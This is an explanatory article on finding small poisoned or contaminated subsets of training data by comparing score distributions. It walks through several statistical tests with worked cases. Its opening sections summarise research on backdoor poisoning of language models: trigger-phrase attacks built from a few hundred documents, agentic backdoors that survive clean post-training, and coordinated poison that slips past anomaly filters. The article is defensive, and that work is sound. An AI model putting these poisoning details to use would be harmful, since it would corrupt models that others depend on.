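# Detecting small contaminated subsets of training data from distribution-level statistics

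## What is being looked for, and what is compared with what?

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, which together are called its training data. For a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, most of these examples are text from the public web, such as encyclopaedia articles, forum threads, program code and personal blogs. Developers first train the model to predict this text piece by piece (pretraining). They then train it on a far smaller set of chosen examples so that it follows instructions and declines harmful requests (post-training, or fine-tuning where the model imitates example answers). Nobody reads all the pretraining text. A model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) may train on 260 billion tokens (words and fragments of words).

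Contamination that someone planted on purpose is called poisoning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) inserted text favouring one of two named entities into public discussions in the pretraining data, then tested which entity the trained model preferred. A small model of 65 million parameters picked the favoured entity 55.3% of the time when trained on clean data, 58.3% when planted text made up 0.001% of all tokens, and 73.9% when it made up 0.1%. Fine-tuning removed much of this added preference, especially in the larger models.

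Contamination can also be accidental. Suppose a developer plans to test a model on a set of exam questions, and a student has posted those questions with their answers on a homework forum. A web crawler adds the forum to the training data, the model learns the answers, and its score now partly measures memorization. Each page looks like any other forum page. Detection methods treat deliberate and accidental contamination alike, since the statistics do not depend on motive. In both cases, the contaminated subset consists of the examples that do not belong in the training data.

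### How few documents are enough

Earlier pretraining experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model above, that would be 260 million tokens, more than most attackers could insert.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (October 2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each run's training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. Every configuration was trained three times, for a total of 72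 models.

The AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran a study in which they tried to implant a backdoor. A model with a backdoor acts normally until a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in its input. The trigger in this study was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and the model was supposed to answer it with gibberish. According to Anthropic, each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary.

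The team measured success by perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts a text (low for fluent prose, high for gibberish). The attack had clearly worked if the trigger raised the output's perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at all four model sizes. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The attack still worked when the percentage fell by a factor of more than twenty, so the absolute number of documents is a better guide to the danger.

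Anthropic cautions that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues also ran a side experiment on a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and a short round of corrective fine-tuning brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. A document that ends in several hundred random tokens is also not well hidden. The study is good evidence about how few documents suffice, but not about how hard they would be to find.

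In a later experiment, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) used a less conspicuous poison, hidden in ordinary-looking documents such as the notes programmers attach to code changes. Zhang pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that carry out commands on a computer. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest model produced the attacker's command in roughly 92% of triggered tests, and the rate stayed above zero at 0.0005%. The 92% figure somewhat overstates the attack's reliability, because a test counted as a success if any one of 32 attempts contained the command, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The backdoor survived the clean post-training, whereas the language-switching backdoor mostly did not.

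Ordinary checks on the finished model are not a reliable way to detect poisoning. Souly and colleagues compared a backdoored model with its clean counterpart on eight standard benchmarks, and the scores never differed by more than one percentage point. Poisoning can also be cheap. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, at about 60 dollars. The defender's advantage is that, as Anthropic points out, the attacker must choose the poison first and the defender can inspect the data afterwards.

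### The procedure

The inspection runs in five steps.

1. Cut the training data into segments. A segment is any part that makes sense as a unit, such as one website, one file, one contributor's work or one week of collection.
2. Give every example in the segment a score, a single number. It might be the example's perplexity, or a rating from a second language model with instructions to judge how worrying the text is.
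3. Score a reference in exactly the same way. The reference is a sample of examples that the tester takes to be clean. If the scoring program or its settings differ between the two, the comparison is worthless.
4. Compare the two sets of scores as wholes. Does the segment have too many high scores, or too many low ones, or a lump in the middle where the reference has none?
5. Decide whether the difference is larger than chance would plausibly produce. If it is, flag the segment, and then hold it back, examine it or throw it out.

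A per-example threshold, the more familiar kind of filter, flags each example whose score passes a fixed limit. Because it doesn't compare the two sets as wholes, it can miss examples that are unusual only in how many of them there are.

Dividing the training data into segments matters because it can greatly raise the poisoned share within a segment. Across the whole training text of the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 poisoned documents supply fewer than two tokens in a million. If the same 250 were all in one source of 25,000 documents, they would make up 1% of its documents. This helps only if the poison is concentrated. Souly and colleagues scattered theirs evenly, and if an attacker could do that on the real web, no way of dividing the data would raise the share in any segment. But Anthropic thinks attackers are limited more by access to data they can control than by the number of documents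 they can write. An attacker with access to a few sites would leave the poison concentrated in those sites.

The obvious reference for a source is its own past data. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Warren, 2025) uses the term "proactive detection" for checking whether a once-clean source has since come under attack. Any reference is only an estimate of the background distribution, which is the spread of scores that this segment would have if it were clean and which nobody can observe directly. Getting a reference that is both large enough and really clean is often the hardest part.

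### What the test can and cannot promise

Even two samples of clean text will have different scores, so the tester needs a way to distinguish chance differences from contamination. The test starts from the null hypothesis that the segment is clean and its scores differ from the reference only by chance. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. A p-value of 0.01 means that one clean segment in a hundred would differ from the reference at least this much, not that this segment has a 1% chance of being clean.

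Before looking at the results, the tester picks a limit, say 0.05, and then flags every segment whose p-value falls below it. Flagging a clean segment is a false positive. The limit sets the false-positive rate, so at 0.05 the test flags about one clean segment in twenty. Power is the chance that the test flags a contaminated segment. A stricter limit lowers both the false-positive rate and the power. The tester can choose the false-positive rate freely but not the power, which also depends on how many contaminated examples the segment holds, how unusual their scores are, and how many examples there are to compare.

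Testing many segments produces many false alarms. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) retells a story by the statistician John Tukey about a young scientist who runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that he should have expected 12.5 even if there were no real effects. Similarly, if ten of 10,000 training data segments are contaminated, a test with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power will flag, on average, eight of the ten, along with about 500 clean segments.

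Any error in the assumed distribution of clean data also carries over to the p-value. Donoho and Jin show this with measurements of 3,571 genes from patients with two forms of leukaemia. They got a p-value of about 0.00005 when they used a bell curve to represent no difference between the forms, and about 0.01 when they instead generated no-difference data by shuffling the measurements 1,000 times. Both results count as evidence of a difference, but changing only the assumed no-difference distribution made the p-value about 200 times larger.

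### The mixture model

One formula describes a contaminated segment. Its scores follow the distribution

(1 − ε)F + εG

where F is the distribution of scores for clean examples, G the distribution for contaminated ones, and ε (epsilon) the contaminated fraction. To produce one score, draw from G with probability ε and from F otherwise. In a segment of 10,000 examples with ε = 0.02, about 200 come from G. The null hypothesis is simply ε = 0.

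The mixture differs from F by ε(G − F). If ε is 0.01, the share of scores above any given limit can therefore differ from the clean share by at most one percentage point, however unusual the contaminated examples are. If contaminated and clean examples have the same distribution of scores, G equals F, the difference is zero, and the contamination can't be detected from this score with any amount of data.

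Donoho and Jin study the simplest version, in which F is the standard bell curve and G is the same curve moved to the right. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, apply the formula to the training data themselves rather than their scores, to work out how fast a model's performance on clean text declines as ε grows. They prove that the damage generally grows with the square of ε when the training objective is smooth enough, so reducing the poison to a tenth reduces the damage to a hundredth. In the language models they trained, however, the damage grew with a power of ε that was not a whole number.

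### Is anything there, how much, and which examples?

People often conflate three tasks that differ a good deal in difficulty. Detection means deciding whether a segment contains any contamination, meaning that ε, the contaminated fraction, is above zero. Estimation means approximating ε. Identification means picking out the contaminated examples.

For example, Donoho and Jin use a setting with a million scores, ε = 0.001, and a shift of two standard deviations for the contaminated scores. So 1,000 examples are bad, and each is only mildly unusual. A clean segment of this size would have about 1,350 scores above 3, give or take about 37, while the contaminated segment has about 1,507. Fewer than one clean segment in ten thousand would have such an excess, so detection is easy here, provided F is known exactly.

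The amount of contamination is harder to estimate. An excess of about 157 high scores fits 1,000 examples with a shift of two standard deviations, but 500 examples with a shift of about two and a half would produce nearly the same excess. The count above a single limit can't distinguish these cases, so the tester would have to use more of the distribution or know something about G beforehand.

Identification mostly fails. Only about 159 of the 1,507 examples that score above 3 are contaminated. The other 841 or so contaminated examples are mixed in with clean ones at lower scores. Deleting everything above 3 would remove about 1,350 clean examples and leave most of the contaminated ones in the data.

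Whether that matters depends on how valuable the segment is. A developer can drop an obscure website just because a test flagged it, but would not want to drop an entire encyclopaedia for that reason alone. *SCR* (2026) describes a method for labelled images that does the two tasks in order. It first uses a clean reference to screen whole classes of images, then flags individual images only in the classes that look suspicious. On three image collections, it caught at least 98% of the poisoned images in every setting and on average flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones. On the original, unpoisoned collections, it found no suspicious class and therefore removed no images.

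## Why does a limit on single examples miss what the whole distribution shows?

A per-example threshold works badly when contaminated examples score only a little higher on average than clean ones, because many clean examples score just as high.

Two invented cases illustrate the problem. In both, a segment has 10,000 examples, clean scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the tester knows this distribution exactly, which no real tester does. In Case A, contamination raises the scores of 500 examples by 1 standard deviation. In Case B, it raises the scores of only 100 examples, but by 2 standard deviations.

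Suppose a developer removes every example that scores above 3.09, a limit that 0.1% of clean examples exceed. In Case A, this is expected to catch about 9 of the 500 contaminated examples and remove about as many clean ones. In Case B, it is expected to catch about 14 of the 100 and remove about 10 clean ones. If the developer instead raised the limit to 4.26, a clean segment of this size would produce a false alarm only about one time in ten, but the limit would catch only about one contaminated example in Case B and most likely none in Case A. A lower limit catches more contaminated examples but also removes more clean ones.

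| Limit | Case A: contaminated caught (of 500) | Case A: clean removed | Case B: contaminated caught (of 100) | Case B: clean removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.26 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 3.09 | 9 | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| 2 | 79 | 216 | 50 | 225 |
| 1 | 250 | 1,507 | 84 | 1,571 |

To catch half of the contamination in Case A, the developer has to throw out six clean examples for every contaminated one.

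The contamination in Case A shows up in the average of the same scores, which it raises by 500 × 1 / 10,000, or 0.05. Across clean segments, the average of 10,000 scores has a standard deviation, called the standard error, of only 1/√10,000, or 0.01. So the average in Case A is about 5 standard errors above its clean value, and chance alone would push it that far in only about one clean segment in 3.5 million.

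The average is less useful in Case B, where it rises by only 2 standard errors. About one clean segment in 44 would show a rise at least that large. Counting the examples that score above 3 works better. A clean segment has about 13.5 of them, give or take 3.7, while Case B has about 29. Roughly one clean segment in 6,000 would have at least that many.

### Beating the largest clean score, or beating chance

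A filter has to distinguish each contaminated example from the most extreme clean ones, and in a large segment some clean examples score very high by chance. Donoho and Jin (2004) point out in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* that the largest of n clean scores is almost never much above √(2 ln n), which is about 4.3 for 10,000 examples. A limit that spares nearly all the clean examples must be near that level, so most contaminated examples with a shift of 1 or 2 score below it.

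An average or a count only has to differ from its clean value by more than chance would explain. When the tester averages clean scores, the lucky highs and lows mostly cancel out. The contamination doesn't cancel, because it pushes in one direction. If a fraction ε of the examples is contaminated and each is shifted by μ standard deviations, the average moves by εμ. Dividing by the standard error, 1/√n, gives

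distance from the clean average, in standard errors = εμ√n

In Case A, the contamination shifts the mean by 0.05 × 1 × 100 = 5 standard errors. With ten times as many examples and the same contaminated fraction, the shift would be nearly 16 standard errors. The strict filter, however, gets worse with more data, because the developer has to raise the limit from 4.26 to 4.75 to keep the expected number of false alarms at 0.1. The filter then catches about one contaminated example in 11,000, down from about one in 1,800.

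A developer can also count the examples that exceed the filter's limit. At a limit of 3.09, the filter flags about 24 examples in Case B, compared with an expected 10 in a clean segment. None of the 24 is very suspicious alone, since 10 of them are probably clean, but the total is more than 4 standard deviations above what clean data would give. A developer who only deletes the 24 misses the evidence in the total and leaves 86 contaminated examples in the data. In their later review, Donoho and Jin describe such evidence as substantial in total but very weak in each item.

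The size of the excess depends on the threshold above which the tester counts scores. In Case B, counting above 3 gives an excess of 4.3 standard deviations, while counting above 2, where the contaminated scores are centred, gives only 3.2. The higher threshold works better because clean examples become rare faster than contaminated ones further out. Donoho and Jin (2004) found that, for very large samples and a small shift, the most informative threshold is twice the shift.

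The drawback, as in the earlier example with a million scores, is that the result doesn't identify which examples are contaminated. In Case A, even an example that scores exactly 1, the contaminated average, has only an 8% chance of being contaminated. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011) note in *Global testing under sparse alternatives* that the classical analysis of variance, which Ronald Fisher developed for farm trials in the 1920s, can also show that some treatment had an effect without showing which one.

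Aggregates are also more sensitive to errors in the assumed clean average. If the tester's figure for that average is 0.05 standard deviations too low, a clean segment will look just like Case A. With the same error, the filter at 3.09 would give about 12 false alarms instead of about 10. So the average has an advantage in Case A only if the tester knows the clean average to within a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

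### When a threshold is enough

Thresholds work well when contaminated scores lie far outside the clean range. If the 100 contaminated examples in Case B had a shift of 6 instead of 2, the strict limit of 4.26 would catch about 96 of them, most likely with no false alarms. The developer would then know that the segment was contaminated and which examples to remove, and would have little need for a more elaborate test.

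A threshold can even beat an aggregate if there are very few contaminated examples. Any sensible filter would catch a single example with a score of 6, but that example moves the average of 10,000 scores by only 0.0006, a small fraction of a standard error. Arias-Castro and colleagues compare two tests for this case. The first adds up the squares of all n scores and detects a lone unusual example only if its score is shifted by at least about the fourth root of n, which is 10 standard deviations for 10,000 scores. The second uses only the largest score and requires a shift of about √(2 ln n), or 4.3. These results are for very large n, so the figures are rough, but the gap is large.

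Donoho and Jin show that in large segments, a test on the largest score alone detects whatever any other test can when the contaminated examples are very few, meaning no more than about the fourth root of n. For 10,000 examples, that is about ten. Cases A and B have 500 and 100 contaminated examples, well beyond the range where looking only at the extremes works as well as any other test.

### How filters get their limits in practice

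In practice, developers usually set the limit using examples they trust. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues tested a typical early defence of this kind on simple two-class classifiers in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018). They reasoned that people can check a small part of the training data but not all of it.

They split the trusted examples by class, such as spam and ordinary email, and fitted an outlier detector to each class. The detector scores each example by how far it lies from the trusted ones, for instance by its distance to the fifth-nearest trusted example. For each class, they set a limit at the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile of the trusted examples' scores. A limit at the 99th percentile should remove about 1% of clean data. When new training data arrived, they removed every example whose score exceeded the limit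 for its class and trained on the rest.

A limit on single examples worked very well against the attacks it was designed for, in which the attacker computes the poisoned examples that will do the most damage. In a spam-filtering experiment with 200 training emails, adding 20% poison raised the classifier's error rate from 11.2% to 19.5%. Filtering with a nearest-neighbour detector and a limit at the 99th percentile lowered it to 11.4%. For a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s, the same amount of poison raised the error rate from 3.7% to 39.1%, and filtering lowered it to about 7%.

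This is because these attacks are not designed to stay hidden. With a simple classifier, a poisoned example does more damage the further it lies from the genuine data, so an attacker who only maximises damage pushes it as far out as possible, where a threshold can catch it more easily. In a small two-dimensional demonstration, the most damaging point was on the edge of the permitted area.

The filter was less effective against mislabelled examples. When Paudice and colleagues flipped the labels of randomly chosen genuine emails, the error with 20% poison was 18.0% without the filter and 14.9% with it. Flipped examples did less damage than the computed ones but lay closer to the genuine examples of their new class. The defence also depends entirely on the trusted set being clean, since an attacker who poisons that set also poisons the detector.

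An attacker can plan around the filter. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) showed that coordinated poison can get past a broad range of anomaly filters while each example looks normal. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, a 2022 paper on robust training, identifies the underlying weakness as the assumption that poison lies far from clean data.

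Later defences were mostly attempts to find better scores. Several use the internal activity of a neural network trained on the suspect data. According to *SAGE* (2026), activation clustering splits each class into two groups based on this activity and flags the smaller group, while SPECTRE rescales the activity to make unusual directions stand out and then removes the examples with the highest scores. Both use more information about the rest of the class than a simple distance does, but they still produce a list of examples to delete.

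A method that always looks for a second group will tend to find one, so it can discard many examples from clean data. *GradSentry* (2026), which proposes a competing filter for fine-tuning data, tested some clustering filters on question-answering sets that contained no poison. One filter kept only 52% of the examples in one set, and another kept 57% in a different set.

Limits based on trusted data are still in use. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sets one from 50 clean prompts, aiming for a 5% false-positive rate, although it screens prompts to a finished model rather than training data. Fifty prompts give only a rough estimate of a 5% limit, because only two or three of them fall beyond it. The 0.1% limit in Cases A and B would need a much larger trusted set, because even among 1,000 trusted examples, only about one should exceed it.

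Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, show how much the choice of limit can matter. They tested a filter on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, after an attack had flipped 1,500 of 50,000 labels so that a model would mistake dogs for cats whenever a faint pattern was present. The filter scored each image by the share of its 20 most similar images that had a different label. With a limit set from 1,000 trusted images at a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 81.9% of the flipped labels. At a 2% rate, it caught 38.8%. The score has only 21 possible values, so the limit moves in coarse steps, which may exaggerate the drop. Still, the looser limit would delete about 2,400 correctly labelled images to remove about 1,230 flipped ones, and the stricter one would leave more than 900 flipped labels in the data.

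The result can be worse when the poisoned text is fluent. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several anomaly detectors on poisoned instruction-and-answer pairs that read like ordinary ones. The cutoff flagged 2% of the examples, matching the share that was poisoned, but most configurations caught no poisoned examples. Comparing the whole distribution might still have revealed an excess of examples below the cutoff, but only if the poisoned examples' scores differed from the clean ones there.

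## Which test should compare the two distributions?

In Cases A and B, choosing between an average and a count of scores above 3 was easy because the contamination was known in advance. In practice, a tester doesn't know whether to expect many slightly raised scores or a few high ones, so they need to know which kinds of contamination each test is likely to miss.

Most of the tests below are nonparametric, which means they assume no particular shape for the distribution of scores. This suits text, because perplexities rarely follow a bell curve. Here n is the number of scores in the segment and m is the number in the reference. The figures for Cases A and B assume the background is known exactly, as if m were infinite. Sampling error in a real reference lowers all of these figures.

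### The largest gap between two curves

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares cumulative curves. For any score t, let F(t) be the share of reference scores at or below t, and G(t) the same share for the segment. The statistic is the largest vertical distance between the two curves:

D = max over t of |F(t) − G(t)|

The tester computes D by pooling and sorting all the scores, then going through them from lowest to highest, updating the two shares and noting the largest difference between them. The tester then multiplies D by √(mn/(m+n)), which approaches √n as the reference grows. If tied scores are rare, the result exceeds 1.36 in only 5% of tests on clean data, whatever the shape of the distribution.

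In Case A, where 5% of the examples are shifted by 1, the expected gap is 0.019. Multiplying by √10,000 gives about 1.9, which is well above the limit. In Case B, where 1% are shifted by 2, the expected gap is 0.0068, and the same multiplication gives 0.68. About three in four clean segments have a gap at least that large by chance. The test catches Case A about nine times in ten and Case B at most three times in ten.

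One reason is that the gap shrinks in proportion to ε, the contaminated fraction. Even if all 100 contaminated examples in Case B had a score of a million, the expected gap would be 0.01 and the result would be 1.0, still below the limit.

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, ran this test on text from two older OpenAI models, using perplexity as the score and 22,000 texts per set. The gap between the two models' pure outputs was 0.365. For sets in which 1% of one model's texts were replaced with the other's, the proportional rule predicts a gap of 0.0037, and they measured 0.003 or 0.004, depending on which model supplied the 1%. For sets whose mixtures differed by four percentage points, the rule predicts 0.0146, and they measured 0.015. The test detected the four-point differences but not the 1% ones.

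These results probably overstate how sensitive the test would be in practice. The compared sets appear to have shared most of their texts, which removes much of the chance variation. When Dima and colleagues split a single model's output into halves of 11,000 texts, the halves differed by 0.008 to 0.015 with no contamination. Two independent sets would each need about 277,000 texts for the expected gap from a 1% replacement to reach the 5% limit.

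Case B is also hard for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test because the test gives little weight to the tails. The share of clean scores above a threshold varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(F(1−F)/n). For 10,000 scores, this is 0.005 in the middle of the distribution but only 0.00037 at a score of 3. The test uses the same critical gap of 0.0136 everywhere, which is 2.7 standard deviations in the middle and 37 at a score of 3. In Case B, the excess of scores above 3 is only 4.3 standard deviations, so it has almost no effect on the result.

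This weakness is well known. Meissner (2012) notes it from practical experience in *A Tail Sensitive Test for Cumulative Distribution Functions*. *Comparing distributions by multiple testing across quantiles or CDF values* (2017) gives an extreme example. With 20 scores and a known background, the test at the 10% level doesn't reject even if the five highest scores all lie beyond anything clean data could produce.

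The test can also detect differences unrelated to high scores. Suppose 500 of 10,000 examples come from one template and all score exactly 0, the clean average. The segment's average doesn't change, but the cumulative curve jumps at 0 and the test statistic is about 2.5.

### Comparing ranks

The Mann-Whitney test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, asks how often a score from the segment beats one from the reference. Let U be the number of reference-segment pairs in which the segment's score is higher. If the segment is clean, U/(mn) should be close to one half, and the test measures how far it is from that in standard errors:

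z = (U/(mn) − 1/2) / √((m+n+1)/(12mn))

The tester can compute U without comparing every pair by ranking the pooled scores from lowest to highest, adding up the segment's ranks, and subtracting n(n+1)/2.

In Case A, a contaminated example scores higher than a random clean one 76% of the time. Only 5% of the examples are contaminated, so a random example from the whole segment scores higher than a clean one 51.3% of the time, which is 4.5 standard errors above one half. In Case B, contaminated examples score higher 92% of the time, but there are so few of them that the segment's figure is only 50.4%, or 1.5 standard errors above one half. A one-sided test for raised scores requires 1.64 standard errors at the 5% level, so it would detect the contamination in Case B about four times in ten.

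Comparing averages gave 5 and 2 standard errors for the same cases, so a rank test is slightly less sensitive when clean scores follow a bell curve. It is safer when scores have a long tail, as perplexities often do, because a single garbled web page with an enormous perplexity can greatly raise the average but counts only as the highest score in the ranking.

Both methods test for a shift in one direction. If contamination raises some scores and lowers as many others by the same amount, neither the average nor U will change.

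### Giving the tails more weight

The natural remedy for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test's weakness is to divide each gap by its own standard deviation, so that a gap counts for more where clean data would vary less. The Anderson-Darling test does this and then averages the squared results. With a known background F,

A² = n ∫ (G(t) − F(t))² / [F(t)(1 − F(t))] dF(t)

In practice, the tester sorts the n scores and converts each to uᵢ, the share of clean scores below the i-th lowest. The integral then becomes a sum:

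A² = −n − (1/n) Σ (2i − 1)[ln uᵢ + ln(1 − uₙ₊₁₋ᵢ)]

The Anderson-Darling statistic averages about 1 on a clean segment, and its 5% limit is about 2.5. Its expected value is about 13 in Case A and 2.9 in Case B. Individual results in Case B vary widely, so the test catches it only about half the time, which is better than Kolmogorov-Smirnov but not good. Anderson-Darling averages over the clean distribution, and scores above 3 make up only about 0.1% of that distribution.

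Higher criticism takes the largest standardised gap instead of an average. It works as follows.

1. For each example in the segment, compute a p-value, which is the share of clean scores at least as high as its own.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, so that p₍₁₎ belongs to the highest score.
3. For each i up to n/2, compare the share of the segment that has a p-value of at most p₍ᵢ₎, which is i/n, with the share expected in clean data, which is p₍ᵢ₎ itself.
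4. Divide each difference by its standard deviation and take the largest result.

As a formula,

HC = max over i of √n (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

Suppose the 29th highest of 10,000 scores is exactly 3, so its p-value is 0.00135. The share of scores at or above 3 is 0.0029, which exceeds the p-value by 0.00155. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation of 0.00037 gives about 4.2. This is the same calculation as counting the examples above 3, but it is repeated at every possible limit, so the tester doesn't have to know in advance that 3 is a good one.

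Huang (2020), in *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem*, studies a version for use when the background distribution is unknown. This version divides the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap at each score by √(H(1−H)), where H is the cumulative distribution of the two samples combined, and takes the largest result.

The names can be confusing because Anderson and Darling also proposed a test based on the largest standardised gap. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) calls higher criticism a special case of that test. Donoho and Jin point out that Anderson and Darling's version leaves out a fixed portion of each tail. When contamination is rare and samples are large, the useful evidence is in the omitted portion.

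### The price of scanning

A tester who fixes one limit in advance and counts the scores above it needs an excess of about 1.64 standard deviations for significance at the 5% level. Trying thousands of limits and reporting the best one requires a larger excess, because even clean data will look unusual at some limit. In theory, the largest standardised gap in clean data grows like √(2 ln ln n), where n is the number of scores, so it rises only from 2.3 for a million scores to 2.5 for ten billion.

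That formula sets the 5% limit too low, so Donoho and Jin simulated clean data 100,000 times instead. For higher criticism as defined above, the 5% limit was about 4.7 for sample sizes between 1,000 and 125,000. The 1% limit was about 10, and the 0.1% limit was more than 30.

The highest score causes most of this. In one of every hundred clean segments of 10,000 scores, the highest score has a p-value below one in a million. Putting i = 1 and a p-value of one in a million into the formula gives 9.9, so one score can produce a very large result by chance in a clean segment. Donoho and Jin therefore recommend a modified version that ignores p-values smaller than 1/n. Its limits are much lower, about 3.2 at the 5% level and 4.0 at the 1% level.

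In Case A, the standardised excess has its largest expected value, 4.8, for scores above about 1.45. In Case B, the largest expected value is 4.4, for scores above about 3.35. Both are well above the modified version's limit of 3.2, and that version detects Case B at least three times in four. The original version, with a limit of 4.7, also detects Case B more often than not, since the highest score alone is enough to exceed the limit about half the time. At the 1% level, its limit rises to about 10 and it usually misses Case B.

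The Berk-Jones test scans the same limits but measures the excess differently. Dividing by a standard deviation works when a count roughly follows a bell curve, but a count with an expected value of 1 or 2 does not. Berk-Jones instead uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observed count is under two assumptions, that the true share equals the observed one or that it equals the clean one. Writing x for i/n and p for p₍ᵢ₎, and using only the limits where x exceeds p,

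BJ = max over i of √(2n [x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p))])

*Higher criticism* (Li and Siegmund, 2014) compared the power of these tests in simulations at a 1% false-positive rate. Two of its settings are close to Cases A and B, and another has only about five contaminated examples, which have very high scores.

| Segment | Higher criticism, original | Higher criticism, modified | Berk-Jones |
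|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 scores, 8% contaminated, shift about 1 | 5% | 74% | 81% |
| 30,000 scores, 0.5% contaminated, shift about 2 | 17% | 68% | 68% |
| 1,000 scores, 0.5% contaminated, shift about 4 | 85% | 43% | 81% |

The original version of higher criticism is slightly better when all the evidence is in a handful of extreme scores, and nearly useless in the other two settings. The modified version has the opposite problem because it discards the smallest p-values. Berk-Jones does well in all three settings, and where Li and Siegmund found it behind, it trailed by only a few percentage points. Donoho and Jin had shown that Berk-Jones and higher criticism can detect the same contamination when n is very large, but we can infer little from this about samples of a few thousand.

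### Choosing between them

The table gives each test's expected result for the two cases. For the scanning tests, this is the expected value at the best limit. The 5% limit for Berk-Jones comes from an approximation that Li and Siegmund found roughly correct.

| Test | 5% limit | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, in standard errors | 1.64 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Mann-Whitney, in standard errors | 1.64 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
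| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 1.36 | 1.9 | 0.68 |
| Anderson-Darling | 2.5 | 13 | 2.9 |
| Higher criticism, modified | 3.2 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Berk-Jones | 3.1 | 4.7 | 3.7 |

The rows use different scales, so each figure is meaningful only relative to its own limit. Any of the tests would work for Case A, but the tests that scan the tail are clearly better for Case B.

The difference grows as contamination gets rarer. Huang simulated pairs of samples with 100,000 scores each and compared the tests with an ideal test that is given the clean distribution, the contaminated fraction and the shift. When 10% of the scores were contaminated, Mann-Whitney, Kolmogorov-Smirnov and higher criticism were all about as good as the ideal test. With 0.1% contaminated, higher criticism was only slightly worse than the ideal, while Mann-Whitney and Kolmogorov-Smirnov had no power even at a shift of 3.4. With 0.01%, or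 about ten scores, even higher criticism did much worse than the ideal, and counting how many of the highest scores in a row came from the segment worked better. Simple models have an exact limit on how rare and how faint contamination can be before every test fails.

However, higher criticism isn't the best choice when contamination is common. In simulations with 5% to 45% of the scores contaminated, *Non-asymptotic detection of two-component mixtures with unknown means* (2013) found that higher criticism fell further behind a competing test as the share grew. It can also do badly when some items carry more information than others. *Thresholding the Higher Criticism Test Statistic for Optimality in a Heterogeneous Setting* (Chan, 2023) proves this for comparisons such as two tables of word counts, where a common word can reveal a small change that a rare word can't. The solution is to run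 the test only on items with a total count above some minimum, and to try several minimums.

A tester who can't predict the kind of contamination can run two tests, say Mann-Whitney and Berk-Jones, each with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. The chance that at least one of them flags a clean segment is then at most 5%. This reduces power only slightly, since the Mann-Whitney limit rises from 1.64 to 1.96, and it makes evasion harder for an attacker who has shaped the poison to pass one particular test. The tester has to choose the tests before looking at the results, because trying six and reporting the most alarming result is another form of scanning, which the limit doesn't account for.

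### Scores with several dimensions

Sometimes each example has several numbers, such as a perplexity, a length and a rating from a judge model, or the hundreds of coordinates that a neural network uses to represent a text. Sorting no longer works because the examples have no single order from low to high.

The kernel test measures similarity between pairs of examples instead. A kernel k(x, y) is a function that is close to 1 when two examples are alike and close to 0 when they are very different. The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is the square root of

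MMD² = average k within the reference + average k within the segment − 2 × average k between the two

If both sets come from the same distribution, examples are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is near zero. To get a p-value, the tester shuffles the labels "reference" and "segment" many times and checks how often the shuffled data give a result at least as large as the original. With 10,000 examples in each set, there are about 200 million pairs, so the test is slow.

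The kernel test and Kolmogorov-Smirnov can both be described as a search through a family of functions for the one whose average differs most between the two samples. Kolmogorov-Smirnov searches through step functions (whether the score is above t), and the kernel test searches through smooth functions. *A Higher-Order Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test* (Sadhanala, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses another family to make the test more sensitive in the tails. Rare contamination is also hard to detect with the kernel test, because the discrepancy again shrinks in proportion to ε.

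In a classifier two-sample test, the tester labels each example by the set it came from, trains a classifier on half of the examples to predict the label, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the two sets have the same distribution, no classifier can do better than guessing. If accuracy is above 50% by more than chance would explain, their distributions differ.

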